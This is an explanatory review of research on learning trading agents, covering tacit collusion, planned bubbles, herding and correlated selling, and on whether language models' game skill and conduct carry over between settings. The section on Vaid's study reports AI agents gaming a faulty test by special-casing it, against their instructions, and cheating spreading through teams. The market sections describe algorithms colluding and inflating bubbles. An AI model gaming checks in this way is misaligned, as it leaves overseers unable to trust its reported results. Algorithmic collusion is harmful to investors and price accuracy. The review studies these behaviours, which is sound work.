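where $\xi$ measures how strongly the information-insensitive investors respond to the price and $\theta$ how much the market maker cares about accuracy. Dou and colleagues set $\theta$ at 0.1. In their main experiments $\xi$ is 500, which gives the estimate a weight of four ten-millionths. The market maker practically ignores what orders reveal and looks for a price at which the insensitive investors will take the other side.

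Dou and colleagues also ran experiments with $\xi = 5$, as an example of a market closer to Kyle's, but the weight there is still only 0.4%. In both cases the learners face something like a shop's demand curve, so it is less surprising that a result from shop pricing reappears.

### Measuring collusion

The researchers compare the learners' average profit, $\pi$, with two benchmarks: the profit $\pi_N$ of traders who compete and the profit $\pi_M$ of a perfect cartel. Their score is

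$$\Delta=\frac{\pi-\pi_N}{\pi_M-\pi_N}$$

so 0 means full competition and 1 means the traders do as well as a cartel.

A high score can correspond to only a small gain in profit, because when two traders face a fixed price impact, a cartel earns just one eighth more than competitors do. In the main experiments, the benchmark profits are about 49 per trader per round for competition and 55 for a cartel.

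Each experiment consisted of 1,000 separate sessions. A session ended once neither learner's preferred actions had changed for a million rounds in a row, which took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds.

The average score was above 0 at every noise level tested. It was high when noise was very low or very high, and lower in between. With noise orders at a standard deviation of 0.1, the score was about 0.75, and the learners earned roughly 10% more than competitors would have. Profits were similar at both ends of the range, but the learners achieved them in different ways.

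### With little noise, traders punish a large price move

Dou and colleagues let the learners settle and then disturbed them to find out what kept profits up in the quiet market. In one test, they forced one learner to trade more heavily for a single round. It earned more and its rival earned less. In the next round, both traded heavily, the price moved sharply, and both earned less than usual. In the round after that, both were mostly back to normal.

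In another test, the researchers added an unexpected noise order without interfering with the learners. When the order was 0.25% of a learner's typical order, neither learner reacted. When it was 2.5%, 11.5% or 15%, both traded heavily in the next round, by about the same amount in each case. The learners were reacting to the price crossing a threshold, regardless of whose order had moved it.

Economists call this pattern a price-trigger strategy. Edward Green and Robert Porter described it in 1984 for firms that can't observe one another's output. Each firm limits its output as long as the market price looks normal, and all of them compete hard for a while when it doesn't. The threat makes cheating unprofitable, but the firms sometimes punish one another when nobody has cheated.

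Dou and colleagues show the simulated reactions beside those the theory predicts, and the curves look much alike. Some of that likeness comes from fitting, since they chose the theory's punishment length, threshold and probability to match the simulation. Better evidence comes from a test in which they removed the previous price from what the learners could see. The learners then had no way to notice cheating, so they competed, and the score fell to zero.

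Q-learners have no idea that they have rivals, so nobody could have planned this. Dou and colleagues explain how it comes about:

1. Early on, everyone acts at random. Trading heavily does well against random opponents, so it gets high Q-values.
2. As exploration fades, both learners trade heavily against each other. Prices move a lot and profits fall to the competitive level, so the rows for "the last price moved a lot" end up with low numbers.
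3. Occasionally the last price has moved only a little. Trading heavily from there leads back to the low-value rows, so its Q-value in this state gradually sinks.
4. The Q-value of holding back in this state has hardly changed since the early phase, because the learners rarely try it. Eventually it is the highest in the row. Both learners switch, earn more, and the cell's value climbs.

After a large price move, trading heavily still has the highest value in its row of the table, so the learners trade heavily, which serves as the punishment. The result is only approximately a Nash equilibrium, but the researchers' numerical tests found no small change of strategy that would make a learner better off.

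This happens in a market with very little noise. A noise level of 0.1 is about a thousandth of one learner's typical order. Price-trigger behaviour dominated up to a level of about 3, and the other mechanism had largely replaced it by about 20. In Kyle's model with two informed traders, the standard deviation of noise orders is larger than that of either trader's own orders, which would correspond to a level above 100 here. Dou and colleagues also prove that even perfectly rational traders can't sustain price-trigger collusion when noise is high, because they can infer too little from the price about who traded what.

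### With much noise, traders drop good strategies after bad luck

At a noise level of 100, the learner forced to trade more heavily again earned more, and its rival again earned less. This time, though, both returned to their earlier behavior in the next round. The rival did not punish the deviation, and the first learner stopped trading more heavily even though doing so had just earned it more.

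The reason is that Q-learning tends to correct overestimates but not underestimates. Suppose holding back is worth 100 and trading heavily is worth 102. If noise traders happen to buy at the same time as the learner, they drive up the price it pays, and a few such rounds might push its estimate for heavy trading down to 97. The learner then switches to holding back and rarely tries heavy trading again, so the estimate tends to stay too low. If good luck pushes the estimate up to 107 instead, the learner keeps trading heavily, and further rounds bring the estimate back towards 102.

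This affects larger orders more because the same noise order changes their profit by more, so the learners become biased towards small orders. A single learner with this bias would earn less than it could, but when both have it, each benefits from the other's smaller orders, and both earn more than competing traders would. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity", and they call the price-trigger kind collusion through "artificial intelligence".

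The two kinds of collusion respond differently to changes in the market. Learners that care more about future profits collude more in the quiet market, because punishment comes later, but caring about the future makes almost no difference in the noisy one. Extra noise weakens the first kind of collusion and strengthens the second. More traders weaken both, according to the July 2025 version of the paper by Dou and colleagues, although the March version reported that the collusion score rose with the number of traders in noisy markets.

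### Who pays, and what happens to prices

The market maker roughly breaks even in all these experiments, so the learners' profits come from the other two groups.

| Noise level | Each learner | Information-insensitive investors, in total | Noise traders, in total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | +54 | −108 | about 0 |
| 100 | +54 | −88 | −20 |
| 250 | +54.5 | +16 | −125 |

Most of these losses would have happened under competition too. Collusion adds only about 10 per round to the two learners' combined profits.

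The effect on prices is larger than the effect on profits. When two informed traders compete in the main experiments, the price moves about two thirds of the way from its usual level to the asset's true value. With a cartel it moves half of the way, and at a score of 0.75 it moves about 58%. At that score, the learners' profits rise by a tenth, while the remaining error in the price grows by a quarter, from 33% of the gap to about 42%.

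Dou and colleagues found that more collusion also went with lower liquidity, which they measure by how little a noise trader's order adds to the market maker's unwanted holding. Both kinds of collusion had these effects, which could also harm people who never trade with the learners, such as those who use the price to judge how a company is doing.

### Whether it counts as collusion

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Aaron Brown (2025) objected to the word "collusion". Brown, who is not the poker researcher of the same surname, wrote that colluding means having a secret agreement and that the word suggests wrongdoing. The Wharton paper uses variants of the word 322 times in 44 pages, yet its abstract denies any agreement, communication or intent.

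Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour. They count traders as colluding if they earn more than competitors would and if each could make a short-term gain at the others' expense by deviating. The definition at least excludes the ordinary caution of a large trader who worries about price impact, because competing traders in Kyle's model are cautious in this way too and score 0.

Brown's objection carries more weight against the noisy case. In the quiet market, the learners detect heavy trading and deter it by how they respond, which is much of what a human cartel does. In the noisy market, they only share a bias. Dou and colleagues concede in the July version that this may not count as collusion in Calvano's sense, but argue that it does much the same damage to prices and liquidity and arises just as reliably. Researchers who study pricing algorithms have had a similar argument. *Online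 Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes recent work that warns against confusing high prices with collusion, including a proposal by Hartline to treat some cases as firms separately failing to compete.

Calling the behavior collusion has consequences under competition law. The law has traditionally focused on agreement or communication, so Goldstein concludes that regulators may need a different approach for algorithms. But if a learning bias causes the behavior, banning collusion would achieve little, because each program is already designed to maximize its own profit and is failing to do so.

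### Simple and identical learners

In the main experiments, both traders use the same very basic algorithm, Q-learning, with the same settings. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices, and cites work in which Q-learners that explored enough didn't collude. Dou and colleagues chose Q-learning partly because it is easy to interpret and underlies more advanced methods, and they acknowledge that real trading programs may work differently.

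Letting the learners remember more past prices strengthened price-trigger collusion, so in the quiet market a somewhat better-informed trader colludes more. Replacing the market maker's method with Q-learning didn't change the results.

The forgetting rate matters much more. A learner with $\alpha=0.1$ judges an action mainly by its last ten or so tries, while one with $\alpha=0.001$ averages over about a thousand and is much harder to mislead by bad luck. These are the approximate scores in the noisy market when each trader uses one or the other:

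| This trader's forgetting rate | Score if the rival uses 0.001 | Score if the rival uses 0.1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.001 (careful) | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 (crude) | 0.1 | 0.8 |

(A score above 1 is possible for one trader because it can earn more than an equal share of a cartel's profit.)

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The careful algorithm does better whatever the rival uses, but two careful traders lose most of the extra profit that two crude ones earn. Trading firms spend heavily on better algorithms, so one would expect them to end up in the top left corner.

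Dou and colleagues disagree, arguing that a trader who upgraded would soon force the others to upgrade too, leaving everyone with little profit, so nobody has a reason to start. To test this, they added a second layer of Q-learning that let each program choose its own forgetting rate, and the programs settled on crude rates. This shows that it is possible for nobody to upgrade when the same two learners meet for millions of rounds. A real market also has newcomers, who have no share of existing profits to protect and could do well with a careful algorithm until the others caught up.

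More capable learners don't all behave this way. In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) trained investors by deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with a neural network. In their market, returns are partly predictable and trades move prices, with settings chosen to match real data. They compared the investors with an ideal trader who knows exactly how the market works. The investors behaved in the same ways as the ideal trader, though in some conditions to a lesser degree.

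However, the caution that Q-learners show under noise also appears in other markets. In slides discussing the work of Dou and colleagues, Hao Yang lists similar findings. Market makers that use Q-learning fail to undercut one another, and in Yang's own simulations, speculators that use it attack a currency less often. The second result shows that the same bias can be good for stability. Yang also asked whether a program whose behaviour matches economic theory has learned the theory's principles, given that it can't reason about its opponents.

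### Planning traders who create bubbles

The Q-learners so far only react to what has happened. In a follow-up, the same three researchers gave the traders a planning module, which lets them work out how today's trades will affect tomorrow's opportunities. They also added two groups to the market: trend-followers, who buy because the price has been rising, and arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing but have limited means.

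Informed traders can exploit trend-followers by buying together after good news, pushing the price above the asset's value, and selling once the trend-followers have joined in. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, points out two obstacles to this strategy. Once the price is far too high, each informed trader wants to sell before the others. If one of them cheats so early that no bubble forms, the others have few ways to punish them.

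To illustrate the first problem, suppose two traders have pushed an asset worth $100 up to $110 and plan to sell half their shares today and half tomorrow. If today's sales bring the price down to $106, either would rather sell everything at today's price. Each can foresee this, so the plan may fail before it starts.

In the simulations, the planning traders overcame both obstacles without communicating. They learned a more elaborate set of price triggers, and when there was enough trend-following, they repeatedly created bubbles and then sold. Goldstein's chart of one such episode shows the traders amplifying a genuine rise in the asset's value and then unwinding their positions until the price returns to that value. The reactive Q-learners didn't do this.

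So greater ability doesn't reliably make learning traders more competitive. A longer memory of past outcomes removed most of the collusion in noisy markets, but the ability to plan allowed a new and more harmful form of it. That form depends on there being enough people who buy because the price is rising, and on arbitrageurs being too weak to stop them.

### Herding among AI investors

A third paper from the group, *Human Edge, Machine Limits*, is a theoretical study of whether AI investors outperform people. Lewis (2026) reprints its abstract in *Equity Prediction Markets*, a round-up of new research. The AI investors start with different algorithms and learn from market data, while the human investors have better private information but differ in how well they reason about others.

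The AI investors converge on similar trading rules, which produces herding. As they gain market share, their similar orders move the price more, so each earns less. The most rational human investors can still beat them, partly because the AI investors learn from data that average investors generate. However, the model assumes that people have an information advantage, so its results are not evidence that real investors have one.

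In these papers, similarity among traders can raise or lower profits. Two large traders share a gain when both hold back, but when many traders buy the same things, they compete the gain away, as happened with Kyle and colleagues' crowded strategies. A bank or regulator that knows only that trading programs are similar therefore can't tell which effect to expect.

### Language models as traders

Language models need no training in the market, so they avoid the billions of practice rounds. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) describes Calvano's result as a proof of concept whose practical relevance is in doubt, and examines whether newer systems could collude without the same obstacles. Its language-model pricing agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and apparently harmless changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

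The wording of traders' instructions also affects price bubbles in simulated asset markets. In 1988, Vernon Smith and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment in which people traded an asset whose expected payouts they all knew. Prices still rose far above the asset's value and then crashed. Language models in similar markets reproduce several patterns from such experiments. For instance, prices tend to rise after a period with an excess of buy orders, and trading is heavier when the traders disagree. Instructions that strengthen or weaken a habit, such as expecting a recent price rise to continue, change the size of the bubble.

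The same goes for herding. Following the crowd can be rational when other people's trades reveal more than a trader's own information does. Language models come closer to this rational behavior when they are explicitly instructed to maximize profit. They also show some human biases, presumably learned from their training text.

These results make it hard to generalize about how language-model traders behave. A Q-learner's behaviour depends on a few numbers that researchers can vary one at a time, but a language model's also depends on every sentence in its prompt. A test with one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how the model will trade when a customer writes a different one.

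### Selling at the same time

When millions of people hand their savings to automated managers, the danger is less that the managers hold back than that they all sell at once. Some arithmetic shows how much depends on whether they act independently. Suppose $n$ managers look after equal shares of a pool of money, each one's net daily sales have a standard deviation of $s$ (as a share of what it manages), and any two managers' sales have a correlation of $r$. The standard deviation of total sales, as a share of the pool, is then

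$$s\sqrt{r+\frac{1-r}{n}}$$

Suppose 100 managers share a pool of $100 billion and $s$ is 2%. If they act independently, total sales have a standard deviation of $200 million. If the correlation between them is just 0.25, it is about $1 billion. Spreading the same money over 10,000 managers would cut the standard deviation to $20 million in the independent case but leave it almost unchanged in the correlated one.

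*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* explains a long-standing argument in favour of markets, which is that a well-designed market can work efficiently even when individual traders are naive, as long as their errors are independent. But agents that run on the same model, or learned from similar data, may make the same errors.

Using a variety of models reduces the danger that many copies of one model will all favour the same stocks or trade on the same false report. It helps much less if the managers share a risk rule. Suppose many managers have to cut their holdings after the market falls by 5%. They will all sell after such a fall, however their models rate the stocks, and their sales may push the market down far enough to trigger selling by managers whose limit is 7%. Reducing that risk would mean varying the limits or spreading out the sales.

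The size of such a chain of sales would depend on how quickly other investors step in to buy. A modeller has to assume that speed, and depending on how cautious or optimistic the assumption is, the model can produce a crash of almost any size.

### From the simulator to the market

Goldstein considers the results of experiments on algorithms quite credible as a guide to real markets because, although people may behave differently in a laboratory than at work, AI agents don't distinguish between the two.

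That is a good argument about Q-learners, whose tables contain only prices and values, but it is less convincing for a language model, which can read that the market is simulated. It also doesn't cover differences between the simulated market and the real one, which can make an experiment misleading even if the trader is the same in both. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* cites a study in which programs that had learned to collude in training stopped colluding when the researchers moved them to a different market.

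The length of training raises a related doubt. At one round per second during normal trading hours, 20 million rounds would take more than three years, and 50 billion about 8,500 years. Yang questioned whether anyone trains a trading program for so long. Dou and colleagues reply that hedge funds often train their programs in simulated markets first, much as developers of self-driving cars use virtual roads. This answers the point about time, but it means the programs move to the real market after practising against simulated rivals. Collusion would then have to survive the same kind of move that broke it in the pricing study.

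The experiments show that learning traders can earn supra-competitive profits without any agreement, and they can isolate the cause, as when hiding the previous price made collusion disappear. Simulations cannot show how often learning traders collude in practice, because the researchers choose the algorithms, the noise level and the number of traders. Economists studying petrol could at least look at the prices that stations post publicly, but orders on an exchange are anonymous, so researchers would first have to find out which ones came from learning programs.

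## Tests of whether skill and conduct carry over between settings

The same language model can play a card game, answer exam questions and negotiate without retraining, so researchers can test transfer directly. They have checked whether the models that win one game also win others, whether training on games improves other abilities, and whether a model that behaves well alone still does so in a group.

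### Ranking models on games they have never seen

Famous games such as poker and chess are poor tests of strategic skill because language models have been trained on a great deal of writing about them. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a program that generates new betting games. Each is a two-player zero-sum game with hidden cards. The program randomly picks a deck, hand sizes, a betting order and a sequence of phases, which may include auctions, simultaneous choices or a peek at the opponent's cards. It then plays each game with random moves and rejects those that run too long, strongly favour one seat or contain rules that almost never matter. Of 12,351 candidates, 2,000 passed, and the team chose 50 that differed as much as possible from one another.

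One of the games uses eight cards. Each player starts with ten chips, puts in three and receives three cards. Between two rounds of betting, a player can peek at an opponent's card, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip. The hand with the highest total of card ranks wins, after adding a bonus for a pair of jacks and subtracting a penalty for each king. A model is very unlikely to have seen these rules before, so it has to work out a strategy from the rulebook.

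Twelve models played 40,412 matches, swapping seats so that neither player gained from the better position. GPT-6 Astra came first, at 0.72 chips per game above the average model, and Llama 3.3 70B came last, at 2.56 below. The team then compared this ranking with results on other games, including six they built with the same software: three card games, a board game, a market and a negotiation.

| New games | Rank correlation with the original 50 |
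|---|---:|
| Ten fresh betting games | 0.96 |
| Ten generated card games without betting | 0.83 |
| Six other games, each taken separately | 0.66 to 0.88 |
| The same six games, pooled | 0.95 |

Some models may simply be better at everything, so Shadarevian and colleagues compared their ranking with LMArena, a general leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers. Strength at the betting games predicted results on the six other games more closely than LMArena did. With the LMArena score held fixed, the correlation between the betting games and the other six was still 0.90. The games therefore seem to measure something beyond general ability, but the comparison included only ten models, and the 95% range for the correlation runs from 0.34 to 1.00.

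### What a rank correlation can hide

A rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and there are $n$ models, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. With ten models, it is 0.95 if four separate pairs of neighbours swap places. If the best model instead drops to eighth and the others keep their order, it is 0.66, the lowest figure among the six games.

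The pooled result is a little too encouraging for someone choosing a model, because pooling averages out whatever is peculiar to each game, while a deployed system usually has one job with its own peculiarities. The figures for individual games are also less certain, because each rests on fewer matches. Two unrelated rankings of ten models would have a correlation above 0.65 or below -0.65 about one time in twenty.

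Ranks also don't measure how good the models are. Ten models could all lose money in a market and still rank in exactly the same order as in the betting games. Shadarevian and colleagues did measure absolute skill separately. They solved 27 of their 50 games exactly and had ten models play against the equilibrium strategy. The five leading models broke even on average, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. GPT-6 Astra gave up no expected value on 99.1% of its decisions. This is impressive, but breaking even against an equilibrium strategy is a good standard only in two-player zero-sum games.

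A high correlation may come largely from the gap between strong and weak models, which few buyers need help telling apart. The top four models' margins of error overlap, so the leaderboard doesn't reliably show which of them is best. The order also depends on the scoring method. When the team counted wins instead of chips, the new ranking's correlation with the original was only 0.77.

A more basic limit is that each match was a single deal, and the models kept no memory of it afterward. They could not build a reputation, punish a rival or learn to hold back, all of which matter in Dou and colleagues' simulated markets. Shadarevian and colleagues leave cooperative and multiplayer games, and play over several deals, to future work. The six other games came from the same software as the original 50, so some of what carried over may be skill at reading that kind of rulebook.

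### Bargaining and mixed interests

*VS-Bench* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from 2024 and 2025 on ten games that the models had to read from images. Three games were cooperative, four were competitive and three had mixed motives. The best model averaged 31.4 on a scale where random play scores 0 and a strong reference player scores 100.

The team also tested whether models could predict another player's next move, which should matter whenever players depend on one another. OpenAI's o3 did best overall, with 46.6% correct compared with 23.0% for random guessing. It led in six of the ten games, but in the video game Pong it got only 25.8% right, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A buyer choosing a model to predict moves in Pong therefore could not have relied on the overall ranking.

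In some of the mixed-motive games, open models earned about as much as the leading commercial ones because they settled into behaviour that benefited both players. Predicting opponents well was evidently not the only way to get a good result. All 15 models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but newer models may well have uneven abilities too.

*SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026) is closer to trade. It adapts the board game Sidereal Confluence, in which several players each run a small economy. Every turn they negotiate binding trades, convert resources into more valuable ones and make secret bids for lasting assets. No player starts with everything needed to run their production fully, so a good trade makes both sides richer.

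When Feng and colleagues filled each game with copies of one model, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash earned the most, while GLM-4.7 did poorly despite being fairly recent. When they mixed different models in the same games, the ranking was related but different. They suggest that a model can do well among copies of itself but worse against unfamiliar opponents because it overpays in auctions or accepts poor trades. The mixed tournament had only 20 games, so luck could explain some of the differences.

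The rating system also fits the game badly because it is zero-sum. A model's rating rises only when others' ratings fall, so a deal that makes everyone equally richer doesn't raise any model's rating. Total wealth would measure cooperation better, although it wouldn't show who had bargained well.

The models usually followed the rules and made valid offers, but they sometimes gave up more for ships, the resource players bid with in auctions, than the game's own valuation justified. Feng and colleagues suspect that the models relied on the usual meaning of "ships" instead of working out what ships were worth in this game. A trading system could also misjudge the value of what it trades while sending valid orders.

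These results, like the mixed ones from Kaggle's Game Arena, make the 0.95 correlation look less general. The ranking from two-player betting games is good evidence of performance in other short two-player games, but much weaker evidence of performance in a group whose members talk and trade.

### Learning to reason by playing games

Training is a stronger test of transfer than ranking, because researchers can measure the same model before and after training. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker) and a simple negotiation game. One model played both sides and wrote out its reasoning before each move. The training then made the winner's text more likely and the loser's less likely.

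Some positions in a game have an advantage over others, so the training subtracts a position's average result from each result. If a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1, and the first player averages 0.4, then a win by the first player counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this adjustment, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average score on reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

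The team then gave the models eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

| Model | Before training (%) | After imitation (%) | After self-play (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
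| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the surprising ten-point gain from tic-tac-toe, poker and haggling to reasoning habits that are useful elsewhere. Late in training, the model worked through cases one by one in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. Calculating expected values carried over less, appearing in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions.

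Only base models, which have had little or no training in following instructions, made large gains. The two models that already had such training gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Self-play may therefore have brought out abilities that the base models already had, which other training could also do. Results on six games against Gemini 2.0 Flash support this explanation. The base version of Qwen won 18.7% on average and the version trained on all three games won 59.5%, but the ordinary instruction-trained version won 57.6% without any of this game training. In the negotiation game, the instruction-trained version won 46.2%, compared with 33.2% for the game-trained version.

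Some skills didn't transfer even between games. A model trained only on negotiation won 16.8% of its Kuhn poker games against Gemini, while the base model won 21.5% and a player choosing random moves won 31.3%.

### Were the games necessary?

In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the comparison that *SPIRAL* lacked by training Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate a larger model on either games or ordinary reasoning problems, with the same amount of training data for each. They also had a language model write 26 new two-player zero-sum games and checked each game by having a second model program it independently from the same description.

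| Training data | Average on 13 reasoning tests (%) |
|---|---:|
| None | 45.5 |
| The three *SPIRAL* games | 60.6 |
| Reasoning problems without games | 60.8 |
| The three games, the 26 new ones and variants of them | 62.5 |

Training on the three games did no better than training on ordinary reasoning problems, so most of the improvement didn't depend on playing games. A greater variety of games added about two points, and self-play after that raised the score to 64.9%. The comparison with non-game data covers only imitation, which Liu and colleagues had found less effective than self-play, so this is not an exact replication of *SPIRAL*. Still, the result makes a higher mathematics score after game training weak evidence that the model has learned anything specifically strategic.

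*Stratagem* (2026), which builds on *SPIRAL*, also found that variety helped. It compared training on one game with training on several, and the mixture did best on six of nine tests.

### Adding a cooperative game

All the *SPIRAL* games are zero-sum. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B on two zero-sum games, tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, and on a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi. It then put the trained model into two systems in which several copies work on the same question, debating opposing answers in one and collaborating in the other.

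| How the model worked | Original model (%) | After *SPIRAL* (%) | After *MARSHAL* (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alone | 60.7 | 63.8 | 62.8 |
| In a debate | 72.5 | 73.4 | 76.0 |
| In a collaboration | 79.1 | 80.1 | 82.2 |

*MARSHAL* helped models more when they worked in groups than when they worked alone, as we would expect if it teaches them to work with others. An analysis of errors in the debates supports this explanation, since the trained copies were less likely to ignore each other's contributions or stray from the task.

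However, the effect is modest and uneven. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the trained model scored 7.6 points higher than the original in a debate but 4.5 points lower when answering alone. The largest reported gain, 10 points on the AIME mathematics competition, amounts to three more correct answers out of 30.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that competitive games prepare a model for debate and cooperative games prepare it for collaboration. The debate scores fit this, but the collaboration scores don't, because a model trained only on Kuhn poker averaged 81.5% in the collaborative system, the same as one trained only on Hanabi. Every copy of the model in these systems is also supposed to help find one correct answer, so the tests can't show how the models would behave if their interests conflicted.

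The training opponent mattered more than the game. When the team trained a model on Kuhn poker against a fixed expert opponent instead of against itself, the model still played Kuhn poker fairly well but scored zero in every other game. Liu and colleagues also found that training against a fixed opponent led to smaller gains on reasoning tests, because the model learned to exploit that opponent's weaknesses. A program trained on past market prices faces a similar risk.

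### From economics questions to games

Transfer might also run in the other direction, from written problems to strategic play. In *Reasoning Like an Economist*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Recon on 1,800 questions about economics, game theory and logic. They started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, trained it to imitate a stronger model's correct solutions, and then rewarded it for correct answers. Its accuracy on 300 questions not used in training rose from 48.3% to 63.0%.

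Recon had no practice at playing against anyone, but when it played ten games against itself, 20 times each, the share of matches that ended in a Nash equilibrium rose from 59% to 69%. This improvement is more than twice its standard error, so it is probably real. In another set of ten games, mostly against GPT-4o-mini, Recon's win rate rose from 49% to 56%, but chance could easily produce a difference of seven wins in 100 matches. Recon got worse at Connect Four and tic-tac-toe and still lost every match of nim, which has a simple mathematical solution.

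In the Prisoner's Dilemma, neither side cooperates at equilibrium, so when the model went from reaching equilibrium 95% of the time to 100%, its copies stopped cooperating altogether. In a game about two competing firms, it reached equilibrium 10% of the time, down from 15%. Zhou and colleagues describe this kind of training as a possible way to align agents, or make them behave as people want. A model that reliably finds the equilibrium would serve its owner well in some games, but not in a Prisoner's Dilemma against its own copy.

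### Cheating that spreads through a group

Developers often test a model alone and then deploy many copies to work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that testing a model alone can be misleading. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one test checked for a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Agents that cheated typically wrote code that detected the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it.

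The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most of them copies of GPT-5.6 Luna. Seven percent of the agents who worked alone cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record, which showed each teammate's code and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Ninety-four percent of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

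Another experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's 44% is far above the 7% for agents working alone, even though there was no cheat to copy. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. A single-agent test could therefore have revealed part of the problem if it had used the team's exact instructions. It would still have missed most of the effect on GPT-4.1, which rarely cheated until it saw a teammate cheat without consequences.

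Vaid's results suggest that an accepted cheat works both as permission and as a demonstration of how to pass. Copying fell from 96% to 68% with an added line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so approval matters. An AI reviewer that checked the code rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw these cheats still cheated.

Honest teammates could reduce cheating by speaking up early. When the record contained one cheat but did not show whether it had been accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests.

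The habit of cheating carried over to some new tasks more than others. Among agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%. In networks of 256 agents, each of which could see six neighbours' code, cheating on one problem rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. On another problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The 94% figure shows what can happen on certain tasks and shouldn't be expected on every task.

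Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A good record may not carry over even to a different version from the same developer or a slightly different test.

Vaid's agents also had no competing interests, and all the tasks were programming problems. Trading agents that share a log of approved orders could pass on bad habits in a similar way, but their incentives would differ, and these experiments can't establish how large the effect would be.

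### Cooperation depends on how the game looks

Vaid's agents could see what others had done, but in Cobben and colleagues' scenarios, two copies of a model choose at the same time without knowing each other's choice. The failure rate was 39% overall but varied widely between games. In Chicken, as on the one-lane bridge, the worst outcome occurs when neither side gives way. In Battle of the Sexes, both sides want to make the same choice but disagree about which.

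| Game | Average rate of choosing what is best for the group |
|---|---:|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 47% |
| Battle of the Sexes | 47% |
| Stag Hunt | 57% |
| Chicken | 77% |
| Coordination, where both sides only need to match | 80% |
| No Conflict | 100% |

More capable models didn't reliably do better. Llama 3.3 70B came last by a wide margin in Shadarevian and colleagues' betting games but second of 15 here, at 81%. GPT-5.2 scored 63% and Gemini 3 Pro 46%. Skill at winning and willingness to cooperate are different, so a ranking of models on one can't replace a ranking on the other.

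Models also behaved differently when the same game was presented differently. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken stories, the rate of socially best choices fell by 10.6 percentage points. When they presented the Prisoner's Dilemma with only the numbers, models chose the equilibrium action about 91% of the time. A trading system's input is mostly numbers, so its behaviour may be closer to that of models given only numbers than to that of models given stories.

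It isn't obvious which of these a regulator should prefer. The scenarios count only the two players' payoffs, so a model that scores high on cooperation might also be better at colluding in a cartel. Testing this would require scenarios in which the players' cooperation harms a third party.

Design lessons also failed to carry over from one game to another. Adding a trusted mediator, who privately recommends an action to each side, raised the rate of socially best choices by 31 points across all the scenarios. Letting players exchange messages or sign binding contracts also helped on average, but in Chicken the share of games ending in a crash rose from 6% to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts. Models often went straight ahead when told that the other side would give way.

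### Unfamiliar partners

In the Coordination scenarios, many models matched their own copies by picking whichever option came first. When Cobben and colleagues shuffled the options, success fell by 10.5 points on average. A convention shared with copies may not help with other partners, as DORA's results in Diplomacy showed.

Pairing different models lowered the rate of socially best outcomes by 6 points, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models. The drop was small compared with DORA's, perhaps because language models learn from similar human writing and so share many conventions. The models also made only single choices between two options, which left little room for misunderstanding.

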